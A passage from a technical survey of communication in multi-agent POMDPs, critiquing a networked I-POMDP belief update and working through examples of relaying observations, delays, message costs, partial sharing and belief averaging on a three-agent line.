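Σ_is b_i(is) Σ_{a_j} Pr(a_j | b_j, μ_j) O_i(o_i | s′, a) Pr(is′ | is, a)

Since the message is j's action, Pr(a_j | b_j, μ_j) is 1 for the action in the message and 0 for every other action. Only one term of the inner sum survives. The last factor splits into the probability T_i(s′ | s, a) of the new state, a factor that is 1 if j's frame has stayed the same and 0 if not, and the probability of j's new belief. That belief depends on what j observed, so its probability is Σ_{o_j} O_j(o_j | s′, a) τ(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′). Putting the pieces together gives

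b_i′(s′, θ_j′) = β Σ_{s, θ_j} b_i(s, θ_j) T_i(s′ | s, a) O_i(o_i | s′, a) Σ_{o_j} O_j(o_j | s′, a) τ(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′)

with a_j equal to the message.

The first step contains a mistake. The weight b_i(is) is i's belief before the message arrived, but everything else in the calculation is conditional on the message. A type of j that would rarely have taken this action should lose weight once i learns that j took it. Each old interactive state therefore needs the factor Pr(a_j | θ_j), evaluated at the action in the message. The message removes the sum over actions but not this factor. Chen and Vasal's formula is correct only if every type that i considers possible was equally likely to take that action.

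The omission substantially changes B's belief in the line A–B–C. Suppose B has received signal 1, and A, which names whatever signal it got, sends its action "1". Under Chen and Vasal's formula, all four interactive states in the table keep their weights, so B's belief stays at 0.8. Restoring the missing factor eliminates the two states in which A would have named 0, and B's belief rises to 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.941. Two agreeing signals give the same belief, since their log-odds add up to 2 ln 4, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1.

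Belief messages have the same problem. If A reports that it assigns 0.8 to state 1, the formula includes A's belief but omits the probability that A would reach that belief in each hidden state. That probability is 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0, so the report is as informative as A's signal. The correct update sums O_j over the observations that would have led j to the reported belief, so i cannot skip the simulation entirely.

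| Message from A to B | B's belief in state 1, Chen and Vasal's formula | B's belief in state 1, Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Action: named 1 | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| Observation: signal 1 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Belief: 0.8 in state 1 | 0.8 | 0.941 |

A few months earlier, Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, derived an update for I-POMDPs with messages that avoids the mistake by keeping the factor Pr(m, a_j | θ_j), the probability that an agent of type θ_j would send message m and take action a_j. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), the receiver likewise tracks the sender's possible beliefs and treats a suggested action as evidence about the sender.

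Gmytrasiewicz's factor also accounts for dishonesty. When agents have separate rewards, a sender may gain by lying, so the listener works out how likely each type of sender would be to send the message in its own interest. Chen and Vasal's agents take every message as true, although each agent in their model also has its own reward. Gmytrasiewicz's approach is weaker at the bottom of the nesting, where an agent that models nobody has to take messages literally. For this agent, the 2020 paper suggests a weighted average of its belief and the message, which is not a Bayesian update. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, later replaced the average with an approximate Bayesian update.

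Chen and Vasal's τ also leaves out the messages that j receives. Suppose A and B both received signal 1 and A has sent its signal to B. B's belief is now 0.941, but C's model of B uses only B's own signal, so C expects B's belief to be 0.8 or 0.2. Gmytrasiewicz's τ includes the messages between the two agents, but that would not be enough on a line, where C does not see what A sent to B.

If agents send only their own latest observation, A's signal reaches B but not C. C hears B's signal, and its probability of being right stays at 0.8.

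### A belief about the state is only part of a belief

Chen and Vasal argue that belief messages remove the need for an agent to maintain infinitely nested beliefs about others. But these messages are distributions over only the hidden state, while each agent's belief in their model also covers its neighbours' types.

In the task where two agents, A and B, must both name the state correctly, suppose B assigns probability 0.8 to state 1. B's best answer still depends on whether it thinks A follows its own signal or always names 0. B sends the same message, 0.8, in both cases, so A still needs a belief about B's belief about A to predict what B will do, and the regress remains.

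The regress ends if B is a level-0 agent, since its belief then covers only s. However, the networked model gives every agent a belief about its neighbours, which a level-0 agent does not have. In Gmytrasiewicz's framework, a message can carry probabilities for any variable in the sender's interactive belief. B could also send A the probability it gives to A following its signal.

### The algorithm and its convergence

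Chen and Vasal's algorithm repeats five steps, which all agents perform at the same time:

1. Observe o_i and receive the reward.
2. Send a message to every neighbour.
3. Update the belief with the observation and the neighbours' messages.
4. Update the value function.
5. Choose an action and carry it out.

The fourth step uses a backup, which computes a new estimate of how good a type is from the old estimates for the types that may follow it:

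(HU)(θ_i, μ_j) = max over a_i of { Σ_is b_i(is) ER_i(is, a_i) + γ Σ_{o_i} Pr(o_i | a_i, b_i) U(θ_i′) }

ER_i is the immediate reward, averaged over j's probable actions, and θ_i′ is i's type after i updates its belief with a_i, o_i and μ_j.

The convergence proof shows that H brings any two value functions closer together. Let ‖V − U‖ be the largest difference between V and U over all types and messages. Take one type and one message, and let a* be the best action according to V. An agent that used U could also choose a*, so HV exceeds HU by at most the difference between the two values of a*. The immediate reward is the same in both and cancels. What remains is γ times an average of differences between V and U, none of which is larger than ‖V − U‖. Swapping V and U gives the same bound in the other direction, so

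‖HV − HU‖ ≤ γ ‖V − U‖

When γ is below 1, this makes H a contraction. By the contraction mapping theorem, H therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated backups converge to it from any initial value function.

Chen and Vasal's proof, as written, has a gap. Their lemmas compare V at one message with U at another. The two messages lead to different beliefs and expected rewards, so the terms do not cancel. Using the same message on both sides, as above, closes the gap, and the convergence result still holds.

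Convergence takes few backups. In Gmytrasiewicz's version, the error also shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each backup, and 73 backups are enough to bring it below 0.01 when γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1. But each backup has to cover all types, and there are infinitely many. The algorithm as listed performs one backup per time step. If an agent updates only the value of its current type, the proof does not apply unless the agent keeps returning to every type that matters.

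The backup also reuses the last message in the next belief update, as if no new one could arrive, although it averages over i's next observation. Suppose B gets a fresh signal at every step and sends it to C, which has no signals of its own. C has just received a 1, so its belief in state 1 is 0.8. It can name the state now or wait, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The backup assumes that the next message will again be a 1, which would raise C's belief to 0.941 and make waiting worth 0.9 × 0.941 = 0.847. This is more than the 0.8 for naming the state now, so C waits.

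In fact, the next message is a 1 with probability only 0.68. If it is a 0, C's belief falls back to 0.5, and C's best option is to wait again, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Waiting now is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.72) ≈ 0.783, so C should name the state at once, which is worth 0.8. The backup in Gmytrasiewicz's model avoids this error by averaging over the next message and the next observation together.

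The expected reward has a similar defect with action messages. The message reports j's last action, and Chen and Vasal condition j's next action on it. If they do this as in their proof, where the message determines the action with certainty, agent i will always expect j to repeat its last action.

### Best replies and team optima

The fixed point of H is the value of agent i's best reply to the actions it predicts from j. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define the solution of an I-POMDP this way, and left open how these solutions relate to equilibria. Chen and Vasal's abstract sets the goal of maximising the return averaged over the whole network, but their introduction has each agent maximising its own average reward. Their proof covers only the second goal, and only given whatever predictions each agent makes.

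Even with a shared reward, A and B may not settle on the better policy. If they face the same naming task and act before any informative message has arrived, they may both follow their signals, or they may get stuck always naming 0, which wins less often.

The lowest level of nested reasoning determines which of the two results it produces. A level-0 agent treats its partner as noise that names 0 with some probability q. If the agent has received signal 1, naming 1 wins with probability 0.8(1 − q) and naming 0 wins with probability 0.2q, so it follows its signal if q is below 0.8. Every higher level then does the same. If q is above 0.8, the level-0 agent always names 0, and so does every higher level. The value functions converge in both cases.

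This example also undermines a corollary in which Chen and Vasal apply their algorithm to decentralised control. They start from a problem in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), where several controllers minimise a common cost and share part of their histories in a memory they can all read. Nayyar and colleagues solve it by imagining a coordinator who sees only the shared memory. The coordinator jointly chooses a prescription for each controller, which is a rule from that controller's private information to an action.

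Chen and Vasal rewrite this as a networked I-POMDP and conclude that their algorithm finds the optimal strategy, but this does not follow because their algorithm has no coordinator. In a one-step control version of the naming task, the cost is 1 unless both controllers are right. The shared memory starts empty, as in Nayyar and colleagues' model. The coordinator compares pairs of prescriptions and picks "follow your signal" for both controllers, which has an expected cost of 0.36. Agents running Chen and Vasal's algorithm can instead both settle on "always name 0", which has an expected cost of 0.5.

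The translation between the two models has other problems. Chen and Vasal use the coordinator's belief update as the transition function, which should describe how the hidden state changes. They also draw an edge between two controllers that share memory. Since all controllers read the same memory, this graph connects every pair. Even if the corollary were true, the result would not extend to a sparse network such as A–B–C, where C does not know what B hears from A.

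### Base stations sharing a spectrum

Chen and Vasal did not test the model or the algorithm in experiments, but they work out a second, theoretical application. Several base stations transmit on the same radio spectrum, and each serves one user. Two stations are neighbours if a backhaul link (a connection between stations) joins them. Each time slot begins with a contention phase, in which the stations draw random numbers to decide the order of their turns. At its turn, a station either transmits for the rest of the slot or stays silent.

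The rate at which station i's user receives data is

R_i = W log₂(1 + SINR_i)

where W is the bandwidth and SINR_i is the strength of i's signal divided by the noise plus the interference from all other transmitting stations. Each station keeps a running average of its rate, X̄_i. The network's aim is to maximise Σ_i log X̄_i, a standard compromise between speed and fairness. The logarithm makes a doubling of one user's rate worth the same whether that user was fast or slow, and a user who never receives anything pulls the sum towards minus infinity.

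In the I-POMDP version, station i's hidden state consists of its user's average rate and the strengths of the channels from all stations to that user. The station observes its own average rate, signal strength and interference from the previous slot. Its reward for a slot is the increase in log X̄_i, so the rewards of all stations add up to the network's objective. Messages may carry actions or observations. From this, Chen and Vasal conclude that their algorithm gives the optimal strategy.

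Each station's reward covers only its own user. Suppose two stations' signals each reach both users at 100 times the noise level. If both stations transmit, each user has an SINR of 100/101 and a rate of about 0.99 W. If only the station with the first turn transmits, its user's rate is W log₂(101) ≈ 6.66 W. Each station has the first turn in half the slots, so each user averages about 3.33 W, more than three times the rate when both transmit.

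The algorithm will not find this arrangement. A station that stays silent gets a rate of 0 for that slot and a lower average afterwards, so transmitting is better for it whatever the other station does in that slot. Its only reason to stay silent would be that the other station might do the same for it later. At level 0, the other station is treated as noise and does not respond, so the station always transmits. A level-1 station predicts that its neighbour always transmits, so it transmits too, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level. Both users get 0.99 W.

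Giving every station the sum of all rewards would remove this conflict of interest, but each station would then need to know the average rates of the other users, which its hidden state does not include. The graph also omits some interference, because T_i depends only on the actions of stations with a backhaul link to i, while every station close enough to i interferes with it. Two nearby stations without such a link lower each other's rates, and neither has a model of the other.

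## Messages that carry observations

In the line A–B–C, C's accuracy rises only when A's signal reaches C through B. If B forwards A's signal along with its own, C holds all three signals after two steps and identifies the state correctly with probability 0.896 instead of 0.8.

No message can be more useful than the sender's full history. An agent computes every message from its own history, so a receiver that has that history and knows the sender's policy can compute the message itself. A team that exchanges all its observations before every action is therefore an MPOMDP, whose value is an upper bound for every message type. The team doesn't need to exchange actions as well, because every agent computes the same pooled belief and looks up the same joint action, so it knows what the others are doing.

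### What relaying costs

The first drawback of sending observations is the traffic. Suppose 100 agents stand in a line and each gets a new observation at every step. If agents send their observations only to their neighbours, the network carries 198 observations per step, one in each direction over 99 edges. If they relay everything, each observation crosses all 99 edges, so there are 9,900 transmissions per step, 99 of them on the channel into the last agent.

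Relayed observations also need labels. If a fourth agent D is a neighbour of both A and C, A's signal reaches C twice, once through B and once through D. If C treated the copies as two separate signals, it would add 2 ln 4 to its log-odds instead of ln 4. A label with the original sender's name and the time step prevents this, but with 100 agents the name alone takes seven bits, while the observation takes one. Beliefs are harder to protect against double counting, because they have already merged the evidence into one number.

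Labels also make it safe to send a message twice, which helps when channels lose messages. If each transmission succeeds with probability 0.9, C is right with probability 0.878. Sending every message twice raises the success probability of each hop to 0.99 and C's accuracy to 0.894, but doubles the traffic.

The third drawback is delay. *Online Adversarial Stabilization of Unknown Networked Systems* (2022) defines the information delay between two subsystems as the length of the shortest path between them on the communication graph, so information from d hops away is d steps old. If the hidden state never changes, the only effect of delay is that C has to wait. If the state flips with probability 0.1 per step, A's signal is right about the current state with probability 0.692 by the time it reaches C. After ten hops, the probability would be 0.532, little better than chance.

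### How much old news to keep

Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith (2008), in *Information State for Markov Decision Processes with Network Delays*, worked out how much history a controller needs when news arrives late. In their model, one central controller chooses the actions for every subsystem and receives subsystem i's exact state N_i steps late. Subsystem i's state takes M_ij extra steps to influence subsystem j. They define

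d_i = max{N_i, max_k (N_k − M_ki − 1)}

b_i = max{d_i, max_j (d_j + M_ij)} − N_i

where k runs over the subsystems that influence i, and j over those that i influences. The controller needs only the last d_i actions it applied to subsystem i and the last b_i + 1 states it received from i. Everything older is irrelevant to the best choice.

Suppose the controller sits at C, observations travel one hop per step, and each subsystem's next state depends on its neighbours' current states, so every M is 0. The delays are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the formulas give d = 2, 1, 0 and b = 0, 1, 1. The controller keeps one state of A, two of B and two of C, along with A's last two actions and B's last one. If every state and action has two possible values, the memory has 2⁸ = 256 possible values, however long the process has run. The same researchers later added a delay before actions take effect,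 and *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays* (2011) shows that the bound on the history still depends only on the graph and the delays.

The result depends on the controller observing exact states. In the example, once the controller knows the true states of A, B and C at the same step, older states add no information. Noisy signals never reveal the states exactly, so in A–B–C even the oldest signal remains informative, and an agent has to keep either a belief about the states or all the signals. The result also assumes a single controller, whereas A, B and C would each act on different information.

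Teams without a controller can share all their information after a fixed delay. In k-step delayed communication, which Al-Husseini and colleagues define formally, each agent at step t knows everyone's history up to step t − k and its own history since. All agents can compute the same belief from the shared history. In the chain A–B–C, relaying messages gives each agent at least this much information with k = 2. If each agent has two possible observations per step, an agent then has to consider at most 16 possibilities for the other two agents' recent observations. This number doesn't grow with time, which makes planning easier.

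Delays can also be random and unknown to the agents, as in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026), where each link has a newly drawn delay at every step. Suppose the state flips with probability 0.1 per step and a signal is equally likely to be new or five steps old. A new signal is right about the current state with probability 0.8, and an old one with probability 0.598. Without a time stamp, the receiver can't tell which it has, so it can only use the average, 0.699.

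### Paying for messages

The Dec-POMDP-Com, which Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) present in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, extends a Dec-POMDP with an alphabet of messages Σ and a communication cost function C_Σ. The null message stands for sending nothing and has zero cost. At each step the agents act, observe and then send messages, which arrive immediately. Each agent has one policy for actions and another for messages. Goldman and Zilberstein concentrate on joint exchange, in which both agents send whenever either starts an exchange, and the team incurs the communication cost once.

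Sending observations is provably as good as using any other message alphabet if the agents' observations together reveal the hidden state and all messages except the null message cost the same. Under the first condition, an agent can't add anything useful to its observation, and under the second, a shorter message doesn't reduce the cost. Each agent then needs to send only its latest observation. If costs differ, shorter messages can be better. For example, two robots trying to meet might each send one coordinate, or their distance from a known landmark.

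In A–B–C, the first condition fails because three noisy signals don't reveal the state. An agent that has received several signals since the last exchange has to send all of them or a count.

Message costs also affect when an agent should stay silent. Suppose each message costs the team c, whatever its length. A sends its signal to B, and B sends both signals to C in one message. The total cost is 2c for a gain of 0.096, so relaying is worthwhile if c is below 0.048. The team does better if B sends only when its signal agrees with A's, which happens with probability 0.68, because C would follow its own signal anyway if the two disagreed. The expected cost then falls to 1.68c, and relaying is worthwhile up to c ≈ 0.057. C can also infer from B's silence that A and B disagree.

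The timing of an exchange also matters. In *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011), two robots move towards each other with uncertain success, and a simple rule computes the earliest time at which an exchange lowers the expected cost of meeting. In one setting, robots five units apart should communicate at time 4 if a message costs 1, and at time 9 if it costs 10. A message corrects more once the robots' positions have become less certain, so it makes sense to send an expensive one later.

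### Exchanging histories at fixed intervals

A team can communicate on a fixed schedule instead of deciding when to communicate. *Introducing Communication in Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Iwanari, Yabu and colleagues, 2008) adds such a schedule to the ND-POMDP of Nair and colleagues. All agents follow small policies for k steps, then exchange their complete histories. This gives them a shared belief, which they use to choose the next set of small policies.

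Exchanging observations reduces the size of the policies, which otherwise grows exponentially with the number of steps. The number of possible beliefs after an exchange also grows exponentially, so Iwanari and colleagues plan only for a fixed set of representative beliefs and use the best available plan for any other belief. With c exchanges, |B| representative beliefs and |Ω| possible observations per agent, the policy size is on the order of (1 + c|B|)|Ω|^k. For six exchanges, ten beliefs, two possible observations and k = 2, this gives 244.

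On a network of four sensors, SPIDER, a planner that finds the best joint policy without communication, could plan only four steps ahead, and LID-JESP could plan about six. The slowest of the new algorithms produced policies for 20 steps in at most 80 seconds.

These policies are no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The belief after an exchange depends on every agent's policy, so C's policy now matters directly to A, and locality of interaction fails. The extended version of SPIDER therefore searches greedily. The model also treats each exchange as a single phase, although histories passed from neighbour to neighbour along a line of 100 agents would need 99 steps to reach everyone. Iwanari and colleagues leave neighbour-only exchanges and exchanges at arbitrary times to future work.

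### Asking when it matters

In Melo, Spaan and Witwicki's *QueryPOMDP*, an agent can query another agent's local state, but each query carries a penalty. Every agent sees its own local state exactly. At each step, an agent chooses an ordinary action and, optionally, a query, which returns the other agent's state or nothing. To plan, the agent assumes that the others follow the best policy for a fully observable world, which turns its own problem into a single-agent POMDP.

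Two robots in separate rooms have to pass through one doorway to reach their goals, and receive a large penalty if they collide there. When there is no penalty for queries, the planning robot makes one in every cell it passes through. With a penalty of 0.3 per query, it makes them only in a few cells next to the doorway. With noisy movement, the reported frequencies add up to about 7.7 queries per run without the query penalty and 1.3 with it.

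The assumption about the others is reasonable only if agents rarely interact and can query each other when they do. Querying is also slow on a sparse graph. If C asks A for its signal, the request takes two steps and the answer another two, so C waits twice as long as it would if A had sent the signal unasked.

In *Efficient Offline Communication Policies for Factored Multiagent POMDPs* (Messias, Spaan and Lima, 2011), an agent requests information from other agents only if its local belief does not determine its best action. The method starts from a solution of the MPOMDP, which gives the value of each joint action at every pooled belief. An agent knows only the part of that belief that concerns its own surroundings. For each of its actions, it computes the highest and lowest value that any pooled belief consistent with its local one could give. If one action's lowest value is at least as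 high as every other action's highest value, the agent can take that action without requesting information.

Usually these ranges overlap. Linear programs then check whether a different action would be better at any consistent pooled belief. If so, the method searches for the smallest set of other agents' beliefs that would settle the choice. It does this before execution for a sample of local beliefs and stores the answers in a map. During execution, each agent finds the nearest entry and requests the beliefs listed there. Agents can also learn similar rules from experience, without a value function for the whole team.

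In A–B–C, C should ask under this test because A and B might both contradict its signal. If C had two agreeing signals of its own, A and B could at most bring its log-odds back to zero, so C could answer at once. The test does not account for how likely C's answer is to change, so C asks every time, although the other signals change its answer in only 16 per cent of cases. The probability of a change would matter if sending messages carried a penalty.

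In three simulated tasks, the agents used between 44 and 89 per cent of the communication required for full sharing, and their rewards were between 3 and 14 per cent worse. In the largest task, where robots pass packages between rooms, the agents used 58.9 per cent of the communication, and reward over an unlimited horizon fell from 134.0 to 129.7. The test itself causes no loss of value, but the agents' separate beliefs only approximate the pooled belief.

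### Sharing that switches on and off

In most of the models so far, agents' actions don't affect whether their channels work. One exception is the model of Melo and colleagues, whose experiments include robots that can get answers to queries only in certain areas. Al-Husseini and colleagues make this kind of dependence central to their semi-decentralised POMDP, or SDec-POMDP. It extends a Dec-POMDP with a timer τ_i for each agent, the time until that agent can next share information, and a probability distribution F for the next timers. F can depend on the state, the joint action and the current timers, so an aircraft may lose contact because of where it flies.

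Agents share through a blackboard, a common memory:

- An agent whose timer is zero adds its memory, action and observation to the blackboard and reads what is there. A central policy uses the blackboard to choose a joint action, and the agent carries out its own part.
- An agent whose timer is above zero records only its own action and observation, and follows its local policy.

Part of the team can therefore act as one agent while the rest act alone. The blackboard can also relay signals between agents that are never in contact at the same time. If A can write at step 1 and C can read at step 2, C gets A's signal. But a single blackboard doesn't fit a communication graph. On the line, B shares with A and with C, but A and C don't share with each other. Al-Husseini and colleagues note that the model could have several sharing groups, but they use one.

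The model is provably equivalent to four others. If all agents share at every step, it is an MPOMDP, and if they never share, it is a Dec-POMDP. If the blackboard records everything but agents read it k steps late, it is a model of k-step delayed communication. Equivalence with the Dec-POMDP-Com follows from an earlier proof that a Dec-POMDP-Com can be translated into a Dec-POMDP. The model can also be translated into each of the others, but the resulting description may be enormously larger. The translation into a Dec-POMDP, for example, puts the timers into the hidden state and other agents' complete histories into the observations.

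Al-Husseini and colleagues also wrote an exact planner, RS-SDA*, which fills in the joint policy one history at a time and discards branches that cannot beat the best candidate. They compared the best policies with no sharing, partial sharing and full sharing. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between no sharing and full sharing that partial sharing closes.

| Task | Steps | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing | Gap closed |
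|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 8 | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 | 42% |
| | 9 | 15.57 | 30.90 | 53.47 | 40% |
| | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
| FireFighting | 3 | −5.74 | −5.74 | −5.72 | 0% |
| | 4 | −6.58 | −6.58 | −6.52 | 0% |
| | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| BoxPushing | 3 | 66.08 | 66.81 | 66.81 | 100% |
| | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 100% |
| | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 | 100% |
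| Mars, right side | 4 | 10.18 | 10.18 | 10.87 | 0% |
| | 5 | 13.27 | 14.29 | 14.39 | 91% |
| | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.8% |
| Mars, survey sites | 4 | 10.18 | 10.55 | 10.87 | 53% |
| | 5 | 13.27 | 13.27 | 14.39 | 0% |
| | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| Mars, drill sites | 4 | 10.18 | 10.87 | 10.87 | 100% |
| | 5 | 13.27 | 14.39 | 14.39 | 100% |
| | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.6% |
| Medical evacuation | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 91% |
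| | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |
| | 8 | 8.03 | 10.61 | 10.88 | 91% |

Full sharing helps when one agent's observation changes what another should do. Partial sharing provides the same benefit if the agents can communicate when it matters.

In Dec-Tiger, both conditions hold. The reward is 20 if the agents open the treasure door together, −50 if they open the tiger door together, and −100 if they open different doors. Listening gives −2. Suppose both agents listen once, each hearing correctly with the standard probability of 0.85, and then each opens the door it believes is safe. They hear different things with probability 0.255, and their expected reward is −12.2, so it is better to listen again. If they compare what they heard and open a door only when they agree, the expected reward is 12.8.

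The partial-sharing figures for this task are doubtful. When both agents listen, they can share with probability 0.75. A simple policy is to listen, open a door if the agents manage to share and have heard the same thing, and otherwise listen again. With a hearing accuracy of 0.85, this policy earns about 46.7 over ten steps, more than the 34.72 that the table gives as the best possible. The paper describes the task with a hearing accuracy of 0.75. At that accuracy the policy earns about 34.2 even if sharing always works, while at 0.85 with full sharing it earns about 60.3. The middle column therefore seems to come from a version with worse hearing than the outer two, and much of the gap between 34.72 and 60.51 is probably unrelated to sharing.

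In FireFighting, two agents choose which of three houses to protect. Even sharing all observations improves the result by only 0.09 over five steps, so a plan made in advance is nearly as good as one that responds to everyone's observations. The agents can share only when they fight the same fire and so observe the same house.

In the Mars task, the benefit of sharing observations depends heavily on where the rovers can share them. Two rovers explore four sites, two of which need both rovers to drill at the same time. When the rovers can share near drill sites they haven't yet drilled, they do almost as well as with full sharing. When they can instead share near survey sites they haven't yet surveyed, which need only one rover, sharing gives no benefit in tasks of five or six steps.

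In the medical evacuation task, an aircraft and a boat must be together both to pick up a patient and to deliver the patient. They can share observations only in certain positions where one has arrived and the other is a step away, which is when the first needs to know whether to wait. This limited sharing nearly doubles the reward over seven steps, but over six steps even full sharing adds only 0.02.

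### Choosing the same action with different beliefs

After partial sharing, agents usually hold different beliefs. A joint policy worked out in advance can allow for this because the agents' rules are designed together. But agents that plan as they go, each from its own belief, may choose different joint actions, so their individual actions may not fit together.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, address this for two agents that know which part of their histories they have in common. Each agent goes through three steps:

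1. It lists everything the other agent might have observed without sharing it. For each case it finds the joint action that would be best with all the data pooled. If one joint action is best with probability at least 1 − ε, it selects that action, and otherwise it asks to communicate.
2. It repeats this calculation from the other agent's point of view, for every history the other might have, to find the probability that the other will select the same action.
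3. It estimates how much the missing data would change the expected reward of the selected action, and may ask for the data if the difference is large.

The method suits the task in which A and C must both name the state. Suppose ε is 0 and B has sent its signal to both of them. If A's signal matches B's, A knows the majority signal without knowing C's. If they differ, the majority depends on C's signal, so A has to ask for it. The same holds for C. A and C therefore act without further communication if all three signals agree, which happens with probability 0.52. Otherwise, they exchange signals through B. Both are right with probability 0.896, the same as with full sharing, compared with at most 0.8 if they relied on B's signal alone.

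The formula for the overall guarantee wrongly multiplies the probability that an action is best by the probability that the other agent selects it, as if the two were independent. Suppose A has received signal 1, which is right with probability 0.8, and C has a private signal that is right with probability 0.95. C's signal outweighs A's, so C always follows it, and doing so is always best. Given A's signal, C's signal is 1 with probability 0.77. Naming 1 is the best action in exactly those cases, and C chooses it in exactly those cases, so the probability that both conditions hold is 0.77. The formula gives 0.77² ≈ 0.59.

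Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman tested the method on two agents that look for fires on a grid, with sensors that are right three times in four. The reward measures how little uncertainty remains. On a 4 × 4 grid, agents that planned from their own data without communicating chose different joint actions half the time. The new method and an earlier one that only checks for agreement both reduced this to a quarter of the time while communicating in 12.5 per cent of cases. With all data pooled at the end, the new method scored −7.45, the earlier one −7.55 and full sharing −7.44. These differences are small compared with the reported spread of 0.4 to 0.5. A version that asked for missing data more readily communicated in 62.5 per cent of cases and scored −7.42, nominally better than full sharing.

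The experiment used a lenient ε of 0.8, which lets an agent act on a joint action with only a one in five chance of being the best. This may be why a quarter of the choices still conflicted. A stricter threshold would require more communication. The calculation also grows quickly with the amount of unshared data. If each agent holds ten private observations with two possible values each, the second step must consider 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, before a single action.

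## Messages that carry beliefs

A team that relays observations has to label them, and the number of observations grows with the network and with time. A belief over the hidden states stays the same size however many signals an agent has received. With two hidden states, it is a single number.

In the line A–B–C, a single pass of beliefs towards C loses no information about the state. A sends its belief to B, B adds A's log-odds to its own and sends the result, and C adds that to its own log-odds. C gets the sum of all three signal terms, as if it had received the signals themselves, and identifies the state correctly with probability 0.896. If the prior were not even, B and C would each have to subtract the prior's log-odds once, since every belief already contains the prior.

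A belief message has a fixed size, but it can still be large. A belief over the cells of a 10 × 10 grid consists of 99 independent numbers, while an observation that names one cell takes seven bits. Sending beliefs reduces traffic when there are few hidden states and many observations to merge.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose A and C also become neighbours. C then receives A's belief directly, and also B's belief, which already includes A's. If C adds both to its own log-odds, its total is 2x_A + x_B + x_C, where x_A, x_B and x_C are the log-odds terms of the three signals. When B and C have the same signal and A has the opposite one, which happens with probability 0.16, the total is zero and C has to guess. Their signal is right in 80 per cent of these cases, but a random guess is right in only half. The extra edge therefore lowers C's accuracy from 0.896 to 0.896 − 0.16 ×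 0.3 = 0.848.

C also becomes too confident. Three agreeing signals should give odds of 64 to 1, and C arrives at 256 to 1.

Double counting does not need a cycle in the graph. On the original line, if C sent its updated belief back to B and B added it to its own, B's total would be 2x_A + 2x_B + x_C. Its sign would still match the majority, but if A and B agree and C disagrees, B's belief in the majority state would be 0.985 instead of 0.8. In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) use "redundancy neglect" for an agent overlooking that several neighbours drew on one source, and "data incest" for an agent overlooking its own past influence on what it hears.

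Agents on a graph without cycles can avoid both errors if each one sends every neighbour the sum of its own evidence and everything it has heard from its other neighbours. This rule fails in the triangle because B's message to C still contains A's signal. C could subtract A's belief from B's message, but only if it knew the graph and what B had heard when B sent the message.

### Averaging log-odds

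Agents can let evidence arrive by several paths and weight the copies so that they add up to the right total. They usually do this by averaging beliefs repeatedly. According to *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026), earlier methods took an arithmetic average of neighbours' probabilities, and later ones took a geometric average. The geometric average raises each neighbour's probability for a state to the power of that neighbour's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to one across states. This is equivalent to taking an ordinary weighted average of the log-odds.

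Neither kind of average adds evidence. Two agents that each believe in state 1 with probability 0.8 on independent evidence should both move to 0.941, but any average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. The method that Kayaalp and colleagues call diffusion corrects for this by inflating each observation before averaging. At every time step, agent k does four things:

1. It predicts the next hidden state from its old belief. It knows its neighbours' last actions, which they send along with their beliefs, and averages over the actions of everyone else.
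2. It corrects the prediction η_k with its own observation, raising the likelihood to a power β: ψ_k(s) ∝ O_k(o_k | s)^β η_k(s).
3. It sends ψ_k to its neighbours and receives theirs.
4. It combines them by a weighted geometric average: b_k(s) ∝ Π_l ψ_l(s)^(c_lk), where c_lk is the weight that k gives to agent l, and is zero if l is not in k's neighbourhood.

In the fourth step, an observation gets an average weight of 1/K in a network of K agents. Setting β = K cancels this factor.

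The weights must be symmetric and each agent's weights must sum to one, so that averaging preserves the total evidence in the network. On the line, for example, A can give A, B and C the weights (2/3, 1/3, 0), B can give them (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and C can give them (0, 1/3, 2/3). If every agent instead took a plain average over its neighbourhood, B's signal would end up with weight 9/7 in everyone's log-odds, and A's and C's signals would each have weight 6/7.

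With the symmetric weights and β = 3, the three agents start from log-odds of 3x_A, 3x_B and 3x_C. If they receive no further signals and repeat only the fourth step, each round is a consensus step, in which every agent replaces its log-odds with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. After one round, B has (3x_A + 3x_B + 3x_C)/3 = x_A + x_B + x_C, which is the exact answer, and it keeps this value from then on. C takes longer. The table shows the weight of each signal in C's log-odds, and C's belief when A and B have received signal 1 and C has received 0, for which the correct belief is 0.8.

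| Rounds | Weight of x_A | Weight of x_B | Weight of x_C | C's belief in state 1 | C's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 | 1.667 | 0.386 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 1 | 1.444 | 0.538 | 0.896 |
| 10 | 0.974 | 1 | 1.026 | 0.788 | 0.896 |

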